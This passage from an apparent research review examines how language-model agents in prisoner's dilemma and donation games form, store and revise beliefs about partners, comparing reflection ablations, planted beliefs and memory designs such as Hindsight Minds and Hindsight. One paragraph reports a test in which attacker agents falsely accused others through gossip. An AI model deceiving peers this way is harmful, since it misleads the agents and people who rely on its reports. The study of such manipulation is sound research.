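None of these agents stored reflections, but *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* reports an experiment that removes them. In its donation game, one agent decides whether to give up 1 point so that another receives 5. No pair meets twice, but the recipient posts a public message about the donor, and donors read these messages before deciding. The agents' memories also include their past reflections, unless the researchers remove them. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

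| Model | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% |

Without reflection, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped giving altogether, while the strongest reasoning models hardly changed. The paper concludes that reflection helps weaker models but that gossip is the main reason the agents cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave much more without reflection, but its results with reflection varied so much between runs that the increase could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped giving, although five runs is still a small number.

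These reflections were mostly about the agent's own strategy. The donor is asked which action would maximise its long-term payoff. In one example, o4-mini reasons that keeping its point would lose it future donations of about 5 points each, so giving is the better choice. Other prompts, including the one for recipients, contain a question about whether the other agent is trustworthy. But an agent has little use for an opinion of someone it will never meet again, and the public messages stayed in the prompt with or without reflection.

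Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B may therefore have stopped giving because they no longer had their earlier reasoning about why generosity is worthwhile. This would be like the baker losing a note that regular suppliers are worth keeping, rather than the note about Mara. The agents without reflection acted only on their current observations and the public messages, so they may also have lost their private record of past rounds.

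In another test in the same paper, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the other agents of defecting. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The paper reports that capable agents checked the messages against their own experience, so the written judgements didn't simply override what they had seen. But those judgements came from other agents, and Kumaran and colleagues found that a model holds on more firmly to an answer presented as its own.

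The researchers also replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval, four of the eight models gave about as often as with written messages. The other four gave less often, by 13 to 33 percentage points, though some of these differences may be due to chance because there were so few runs. When the numbers weren't explained, o4-mini's rate of giving fell to 20 per cent. At least for the stronger models, a number worked as well as a written evaluation if they knew what it meant.

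### Putting a belief into the prompt

Researchers can also write an agent's belief about its partner themselves. An early example, now mainly of historical interest, comes from the apple-harvesting game that Mosquera and colleagues reported in 2024. Agents with no assigned personality earned the most, agents told to be selfish earned less, and agents told to be cooperative earned the least. The cooperative agents rarely zapped anyone, even though zapping was the only way to stop a player from stripping the trees. All the groups went for a tree's last apple about equally often, so telling agents to cooperate didn't teach them how to protect the trees.

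In one version of the game, the researchers told all three agents at the start that one of them, Pedro, was selfish and a danger to the trees. The other two then aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at him, compared with about 50 per cent if they had picked targets at random. But the researchers had also told Pedro to be selfish, so the warning was true and his behaviour confirmed it. The agents might have attacked him just as often without the warning. Giving the same warning about a Pedro who harvested carefully would have shown whether the agents acted on the warning or on his behaviour.

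Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, studied beliefs without any events behind them. They gave agents a "belief box", a section of the prompt that lists statements, each with a strength from 1 to 5. The agents then debated exam questions or ethical cases, such as whether an insurance agent who sells a policy is guilty of misconduct. The statements were about the debate topic, not other agents, and the experiment had no social dilemma.

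The researchers describe a change of belief with the formula

new strength = old strength + λ × force of the argument

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's open-mindedness. If a belief has strength 5, the opposing argument has a force of −2 and λ is 0.5, the new strength is 4. The program didn't calculate this. It asked the model to judge the new strength from the debate.

Agents argued more persuasively for a claim when it was in their belief box and less persuasively when the box contained its opposite. They also changed their beliefs more often when the prompt told them to be open-minded, and when they were outnumbered by agents who disagreed. The models differed, and GPT-4o mini rarely changed its beliefs at the two lowest levels of open-mindedness. A belief written into the prompt can therefore steer an agent even if no experience supports it. How firmly the agent holds the belief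 depends partly on other instructions, so telling the baker to be open-minded might make "Mara is unreliable" easier to overturn.

Wang and colleagues gave agents false notes about whether their counterparts were human. These notes are closer to a belief about a partner, and they changed how the agents divided points. But the agents had no record that contradicted the notes. Neither experiment shows what an agent does when a stored opinion conflicts with a record.

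### Crossing the record with the belief

To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the record and the belief separately. The experiment could start with ten scripted rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner defects six times. The model writes a reflection on these rounds, perhaps "this partner is untrustworthy". It also writes one about another partner, who cooperated nearly every time. The experimenter then starts many fresh copies of the agent in four conditions:

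- **Record only:** the ten rounds, with no reflection.
- **Belief only:** the reflection on those rounds, without the rounds.
- **Both:** the ten rounds and the reflection on them.
- **Borrowed belief:** the ten rounds and the favourable reflection on the other partner, presented as if it were about this one.

Each agent makes one choice before it sees anything new. After that, the partner cooperates in every round, whatever the agent does, and all the agents see these new moves. The stored reflection stays the same so that the later rounds can reveal any effect of an outdated belief. The table lists the results predicted by different hypotheses.

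| Hypothesis | First choice | After the partner reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Events steer the agent | Agents with the record cooperate equally often, whatever reflection comes with it | Agents with the record recover at the same speed |
| The belief steers the agent | Agents with the borrowed belief cooperate much more than those with both | Agents with the unfavourable reflection recover slowly, with or without the record |
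| The agent counts the same evidence twice | Agents with both cooperate less than those with only the record | Agents with both take longer to recover than those with only the record |
| Reflection helps the agent read the record | Agents with both respond more accurately than those with only the record | Agents with both recover at closer to the right speed |

How quickly the agent should revise its belief depends on the kinds of partner it might meet. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that untrustworthy partners defect 60 per cent of the time and trustworthy ones 20 per cent. After six defections and four cooperations, the odds are about 46 to 1 that the partner is untrustworthy. It then takes six more cooperations before the partner is more likely to be trustworthy than not, or twelve if the agent counted the first ten actions twice. If partners can change their behaviour, fewer cooperations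 should be needed in both cases.

The experimenter should also run the reverse case, a good record with an unfavourable reflection. That makes it possible to measure the two effects on the same scale. Suppose agents cooperate at first at these invented rates:

| | Favourable reflection | Unfavourable reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Good record** | 90% | 60% |
| **Bad record** | 40% | 10% |

In this example, the events affect cooperation more than the belief does. Changing the record moves cooperation by 50 points in each column, while changing the reflection moves it by 30 points in each row.

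Such a comparison is fair only if the model would normally write reflections like the ones used. If the experimenter wrote "this partner will betray you no matter what" and paired it with a record of one defection, the belief would probably affect cooperation more than the record, but only because it was so much stronger than the evidence. Using a reflection the model wrote about another partner avoids this problem. Another group should receive the record with a neutral sentence, to control for wording.

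The first part of the experiment would take little compute, because each first choice needs only one request to the model. If cooperation is around 50 per cent, the experimenter would need about 400 independent runs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two conditions. Monoli and colleagues had 24 runs for each treatment, with or without reflection.

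Liu and colleagues changed the events in a version of the record-only condition, but their agents had no stored beliefs to swap. Hishiki and colleagues also gave agents only a record, and they list written impressions as a next step. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* compares agents with and without reflection but never gives an agent a reflection about a different partner. Mosquera and colleagues planted a belief that was true, and Bilgin and colleagues planted beliefs with no record beside them. None of them ran the full crossed design, though another group may have.

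## Which memory designs let a belief change when the partner does?

An agent that forgives too readily can be exploited. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma defects in every odd round, then apologises and cooperates in every even round. An agent that accepts each apology and always cooperates earns 1.5 points a round on average, while the partner earns 4. An agent that never trusts this partner and always defects earns 3. Lasting distrust is also correct against a partner who always defects, but not against one who defected once by accident and would return any cooperation.

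A good design should therefore revise a belief in proportion to the evidence, and the simple trust score does this only in part. With *a* at 0.3, the alternating partner's score soon settles into a cycle of 0.41 after each betrayal and 0.59 after each cooperative move. An agent that trusts any partner above 0.5 then cooperates just before every betrayal and defects just before every cooperative move. With a threshold of 0.4, it cooperates every time. The score roughly tracks how often the partner cooperates, but it doesn't capture the order of the moves, which the agent needs here.

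### Scoring beliefs by their predictions

A belief in words can describe such a pattern, and an agent can test it by predicting the partner's next move. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that does this. It extends the Smallville architecture and plays games from the Melting Pot collection. In its prisoner's dilemma, the program goes through five steps after each encounter:

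1. The model works out what the partner played. The game hides this, so the model infers it from its own move and the points it received.
2. The program compares the partner's move with the predictions made before the encounter and adjusts the score of the hypothesis behind each prediction.
3. The model writes a new hypothesis about the partner's strategy, using the full history of encounters. It also sees up to five of its best earlier hypotheses, if their scores are above zero, so that it can refine them.
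4. The model predicts the partner's next move from the new hypothesis and from each of the best earlier ones.
5. The model chooses its own move in response.

A hypothesis whose score reaches 0.7 counts as validated. The agent then stops writing new hypotheses and plans with the validated one until its score falls below 0.7. When no hypothesis is validated, the agent plans with the newest one. It keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each partner.

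The update rule is

new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

where the result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. This is the same formula as the simple trust score, but it measures how well the agent predicts the partner instead of how well the partner behaves. "Mara always defects" and "Mara copies my last move" therefore compete on equal terms.

Suppose the baker plays the prisoner's dilemma with Mara, and the belief "Mara always defects" has correctly predicted ten moves in a row. The belief's score started at 0 and is now 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. Mara then begins to cooperate, and after her first cooperative move the model writes "Mara now cooperates".

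| Round | Mara's move | Score of "Mara always defects" | Score of "Mara now cooperates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Defects | 0.97 | |
| 11 | Cooperates | 0.38 | 0.00 (new) |
| 12 | Cooperates | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| 13 | Cooperates | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| 14 | Cooperates | −0.53 | 0.66 |
| 15 | Cooperates | −0.67 | 0.76 |

The old hypothesis stops guiding the agent's plans after one wrong prediction. After two, its score is negative, so the program no longer offers it to the model for refinement. The new hypothesis is validated after four correct predictions.

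The rule also works when a partner alternates between cooperating and defecting. The belief "Mara always defects" is then right half the time, and its score moves between about −0.18 and 0.18. "Mara defects every other round" reaches 0.76 after four correct predictions, and an agent that uses this belief to plan can stop accepting her apologies.

However, the score hardly reflects how much evidence supports a belief. It can't exceed 1, and one error takes it from 1 to 0.4, so a hypothesis that has been right a hundred times loses its validated status as quickly as one that has been right ten times. If a partner who nearly always defects cooperates once by accident, the agent reconsiders its hypothesis too soon. The full history limits the damage, because the model's input still includes the earlier defections when it writes the next hypothesis.

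This design addresses two of the reasons beliefs persist. A fixed formula lowers the score after contrary evidence, whatever a memory search returns. The model also has little room to reinterpret a move that the program has scored as a wrong prediction. But if the agent avoids a partner, it has no moves to predict, and the score doesn't change.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in a social dilemma with scripted partners, including some whose behaviour changes. The agent ran on GPT-4, which is now very old. The table compares its average reward over five episodes with that of three other language-model agents. PlanReAct is the closest comparison because it also makes high-level plans but lacks a module for writing and scoring hypotheses.

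| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 21.9 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 22.1 |
| Copies the agent's last move | 52.5 | 42.2 | 35.8 | 33.9 |
| Defects until punished, then copies | 42.1 | 36.8 | 30.1 | 31.0 |
| Cooperates for a while, then defects | 20.9 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 25.1 |

The partner that defects until punished comes closest to a test for grudges. The agent has to defect against it at first and then notice that the partner has changed. Hypothetical Minds earned the most against this partner, and Cross and colleagues report that it punished the partner and then forgave it and cooperated. But it did worst of the four agents against the partner that switched from cooperation to defection. A readiness to forgive would explain both results, since it would gain the agent points with a partner that improves and lose them with one that gets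 worse.

Rewards are only a rough guide to what an agent believes. In this game, players walk around a grid collecting coloured resources that stand for cooperation and defection, so an agent can lose points by walking inefficiently. OPRE, a system that learns by trial and error and contains no language model, earned 34.5 points against the constant defector, while Hypothetical Minds earned 21.9. An agent facing that opponent only has to work out that it should defect, so the gap probably comes from faster collecting. OPRE also had the highest average over all ten kinds of partner.

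*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) therefore measures beliefs separately from play. Models play 50-round games against a simulated opponent, where one player tries to make the same choice as the other and the other tries to choose differently. The models forecast the opponent's next action and report what they think the opponent expects them to do. The researchers compare both answers with the simulator's true values. They also score two simple forecasts, a constant 50 per cent and the frequency of the opponent's past actions, because a model that does no better than these may not be tracking the opponent. A similar check in the prisoner's dilemma would show how quickly the Hypothetical Minds agent noticed that a partner had changed.

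Cross and colleagues did test what scoring hypotheses contributes, but in a different game. Running With Scissors is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They compared five versions of the agent, including one that wrote a new hypothesis every time and never scored it. With scoring, the agent averaged more than 10 points against each of the nine kinds of opponent, whether or not it could also refine old hypotheses. Without scoring, GPT-4 reasoned its way to the right hypothesis only some of the time. Most of the gain came from keeping any earlier hypotheses, and keeping more than three added little.

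So scoring helps an agent work out what an opponent is doing. But because players can't cooperate in rock, paper, scissors, the ablation doesn't show whether scoring also shortens grudges.

### Weighing a surprise against a partner's history

Later designs differ in how much past behaviour counts. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives an agent three candidate models of its partner, which differ in how many steps ahead the partner reasons about others. The agent compares each candidate's predictions with the partner's actual moves and chooses among them using follow-the-leader, which in its standard form picks the candidate with the best total record, counting every past round equally. If "always defects" has been right for 20 rounds in which "always cooperates" was wrong, the partner must cooperate 20 times before the two records are equal. With the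 rule in Hypothetical Minds, "always cooperates" would be ahead after two. A partner could exploit the faster rule more easily, but the slower one could leave an agent distrustful long after its partner starts cooperating.

*SOM* (2026) separates two tasks that a model usually performs together. The model first writes down how the opponent makes decisions, as a set of causes and effects, and then uses it to predict the next move. This might let an agent revise one part of the set, such as the effect of the flood on Mara's deliveries, and leave the rest alone.

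*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule instead of a language model to update an agent's beliefs. The agent plays cooking games with a partner it has never met and has to infer which task the partner is doing. It bases its starting probabilities on how many times the partner has completed each task, adding one to every count so that no task has a probability of zero. It then multiplies each task's probability by how likely the partner's latest actions would be if it were doing that task, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

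Suppose there are two tasks, fetching and cooking, and the partner has fetched six times and never cooked. The agent starts with probabilities of 7/8 for fetching and 1/8 for cooking, or odds of 7 to 1 for fetching. If each of the partner's next two actions is five times as likely during cooking as during fetching, the odds become 25 to 7 for cooking. After a longer history of fetching, the agent would need more evidence to change its belief. The rule in Hypothetical Minds does not revise beliefs in proportion to the evidence in this way.

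The agent interrupts its plan only if the partner's actions were improbable under its previous estimate and that estimate had been stable and fairly confident. A single odd action could be noise. Agents with simpler rules, such as replanning at fixed intervals, could earn similar rewards, but they replanned more than 100 times per episode.

Goel and colleagues also measure what they call the belief-action gap, which is how often an agent correctly identifies what its partner is doing but still carries on with a task that doesn't fit. Their agent narrowed this gap in two kitchen layouts. Similarly, changing the baker's belief would not be enough to end his grudge if his memory contained "Mara has become reliable" but his weekly plan was still to buy from Tom.

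The method requires the probability of each action under each task, which is much easier to specify for chopping onions than for keeping promises. The players in these cooking games also share a reward, so the partner has no reason to deceive the agent.

### Judging peers from the record

Agents also need to decide whose information to believe. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had a model answer exam questions after seeing four peer agents' answers. The model first receives only a record of five earlier questions and each peer's answers, and it writes a profile of how reliable the peers are. The record doesn't mark the correct answers, so the model has to judge which ones are right. The program then replaces the record with the profile and adds the new question and the peers' answers to that question.

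The model writes each profile from the raw record, without access to earlier profiles. An old belief therefore can't influence the next one, and the model can't count the record and the profile as separate evidence, because it never receives both together. The first stage also excludes the new answers, so a persuasive argument in them can't change the model's assessment of who is reliable.

In the hardest version, one peer always answered correctly and the other three argued for wrong answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on 90 MMLU-Pro questions when the model could see the peers' answers but not their reasoning. In the last column, the researchers reversed the roles on the new question, so the peer with the good record was wrong and a peer with a bad record was right.

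| Model | Peers' answers, no history | With a profile | With a profile, roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 96.7 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 3-4B (trained for the task) | 70.0 | 85.6 | 62.2 |

The profiles helped all four models while the peers stayed the same. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the peers were ordinary models that all tried to answer correctly.

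Zhou and colleagues take the drop in the last column as evidence that the models used their profiles. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6 per cent when it answered alone, so acting on an outdated belief that a peer was reliable was much worse than having no peers. GPT-5-mini lost only 4.5 points, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully. Zhou and colleagues warn about relying too much on peers that later fail, and call for research on changes in reliability.

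The reversal happened on a single question, and the model had no earlier sign that the trusted peer had changed, so it doesn't show that the models resist contrary evidence. The mistake could have lowered the model's opinion of the peer if the program had added that question to the record and the model had written a new profile, but the experiment stopped before then.

A preliminary test gives weak evidence that a written profile influences a model more than the raw record does. Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, received the record and two peers' new answers and reasoning on maths problems, and wrote no profile. Reversing the roles lowered its accuracy only from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent, so it seems to have made little use of the record. But the models, questions and number of peers all differed from those in the main experiment, and the small model had been trained only to get the final answer right.

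All of this evidence comes from question answering, where a peer's reliability is the share of its answers that are correct and doesn't depend on how the agent treats the peer. In a social dilemma, a partner may defect because the agent defected first, and a profile that lists only the partner's moves would omit that reason.

### Storing opinions apart from facts

A Smallville agent stores "Mara is unreliable" in the same list and format as the missed deliveries. Hindsight, a memory system that Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hindsight is 20/20*, instead has separate stores for facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, neutral summaries of people and things, and opinions. Each opinion has a date and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

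When a new fact arrives, the program looks for opinions that mention the same people or have a similar meaning. The model then judges how the fact bears on each opinion, and the program changes the confidence by a fixed step α:

| The model's judgement of the new fact | Change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Reinforces the opinion | + α |
| Weakens it | − α |
| Contradicts it | − 2α |
| Neutral | None |

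After a contradiction, the program may also rewrite the opinion. These updates address a problem in Smallville, where old reflections stay in memory unrevised. Storing events and conclusions separately should also make a model less likely to mistake a conclusion for another event and count the same evidence twice.

Suppose the baker has stored "Mara is unreliable" with a confidence of 0.8, and α is 0.1. If the model classifies each punctual delivery as weakening the opinion, four deliveries reduce the confidence to 0.4. If it classifies each one as contradicting the opinion, they reduce it to 0. If it classifies them as neutral, perhaps because unreliable suppliers sometimes deliver on time, the confidence stays at 0.8 however many deliveries she makes. How fast the baker's opinion changes still depends on how the model interprets Mara's behaviour, and a model biased towards distrust could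 leave the belief in place.

The double step for contradictions can also help a partner who alternates between betrayal and cooperation. If each betrayal raises the agent's confidence in "Mara is untrustworthy" by 0.1 and each cooperative move lowers it by 0.2, confidence that starts at 0.8 reaches 0 after eight such pairs of moves, although Mara has cheated half the time. Confidence in "Mara is trustworthy" would fall in the same way, so the agent would end up with no firm opinion of a partner whose behaviour is completely regular.

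The steps are the same size whether an opinion rests on two events or fifty. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) criticises Hindsight for reducing the evidence to one number, because the system then can't reconstruct why a score dropped. It also objects that Hindsight changes opinions according to whether they fit new facts, without considering whether acting on them worked. Considering outcomes would mean checking whether refusing Mara's flour left the baker better off.

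Hindsight's reflection step also poses a risk because, as Sheverev and colleagues describe it, the step considers opinions and summaries before raw facts. A model that first reads "Mara is unreliable" may interpret her deliveries to fit that opinion, as the agents that reread their own lessons did with puzzles.

Latimer and colleagues tested Hindsight on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversations. A small open model answered 39.0 per cent correctly with the whole conversation in its prompt and 83.6 per cent with Hindsight. On questions about facts that changed during the conversation, its accuracy rose from 60.3 to 84.6 per cent. This shows that Hindsight can often find the current version of a fact.

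The tests provide little evidence about opinions. The benchmarks measure factual recall, so Latimer and colleagues chose settings that discourage strong opinions. They didn't measure whether the confidence scores rise and fall at a sensible rate, or test the system on partners in a social dilemma. They leave revision that accounts for time to future work.

### Citations, decay, contradiction checks and expiry

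Other safeguards can be added to almost any memory that stores reflections. Du lists several, which the table applies to the baker's belief.

| Safeguard | Use with "Mara is unreliable" | Cause of persistence it addresses | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing the events behind a reflection | The sentence comes with links to the two missed deliveries | A general word hides how few events it rests on | The links may leave out the flood |
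| Confidence that decays without new support | The baker becomes less sure each week | Missing feedback after he stops buying | He also becomes less sure about suppliers who haven't changed |
| Contradiction checks | The program flags punctual deliveries that conflict with the sentence | The old belief outranks new events in searches | One delivery doesn't strictly contradict it |
| Expiry | The program deletes the sentence after a set period unless new events support it | Searches keep an old belief in use | The program may delete a correct warning |

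Du calls such checks necessary but "still underdeveloped". The survey proposes them for agents in general and reports no experiment testing them on beliefs about partners. It compares four recent memory benchmarks, only one of which tests whether systems can discard outdated information, and most systems clearly fail that part.

Some systems let memories fade unless the agent uses them. MemoryBank, for example, reinforces memories that the agent accesses often. That kind of forgetting would preserve a grudge, because the baker's program retrieves the sentence whenever he meets Mara. For an outdated belief to fade, its timer should restart only when a new event supports the belief, not when a search returns it.

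Decay can help an agent that avoids a partner and therefore never learns that the partner has improved. Suppose the baker starts out 96 per cent sure that Mara is unreliable, and the estimate's distance from 50 per cent halves every four weeks without news. After eight weeks the estimate is about 62 per cent, and he may be willing to try a small order. But a supplier who always cheats also gets another chance to cheat him each time the estimate fades.

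Du also suggests that agents periodically challenge their beliefs with counterexamples. With a partner, an agent could do this by cooperating for two rounds and watching the response. Suppose the two are stuck in mutual defection with 21 rounds left, and the partner either always defects or copies the agent's last move. If the partner always defects, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating twice. If the partner copies, the agent loses 1 point in the first round but earns 3 points instead of 1 in each of the next 20, for a net gain of 39. On average, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the partner copies is more than about 5 per cent.

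With only two rounds left, the chance would have to be above two thirds. Real tests can also do far more harm than losing a point or two, such as leaving the baker without flour for a wedding cake. A sensible agent would therefore test a distrusted partner when little is at stake and many future dealings could benefit.

### Training models to revise their beliefs

Most of these designs still rely on a language model to judge what new evidence means, and telling it to be careful may not be enough. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems with a fixed list of possible answers, such as which part of a circuit is broken. After each clue, the model had to state which answers were still possible, and a program checked this exactly.

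The researchers separately counted failures to change a belief after a correction and failures to keep a belief when the new clue added nothing. An agent can make the same two mistakes about a partner, by keeping an outdated opinion or abandoning a sound one. The table shows failure rates, in per cent, for Qwen3.5-9B on rule-discovery problems. A problem counts as failed if any of several attempts goes wrong, so the rates are higher than those for a single attempt.

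| | Failed to change | Failed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 60 | 47 |
| Instructions for tracking beliefs | 69 | 49 |
| Trained on rule problems | 8 | 6 |
| Trained on circuit problems | 34 | 31 |

The instructions told the model to keep a list of valid evidence, recheck every possible answer and restore answers that a correction had made possible again. They didn't help this model, but they helped an older one on some measures. Training reduced both kinds of failure, so the model became more flexible without becoming too quick to change its mind. The improvement partly carried over from circuits to rules.

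Xu and colleagues could reward the model because a program calculated the correct set of answers after every clue. A partner's character has no such exact answer in ordinary use, but if the partner follows a script, an experimenter who knows the script can calculate how confident the agent should be after each move. Training could include scripted partners who reform, others who never do, and others who apologise without changing. The logic problems contained no partners, so it's unclear whether the skill these models learned would carry over to judging one.
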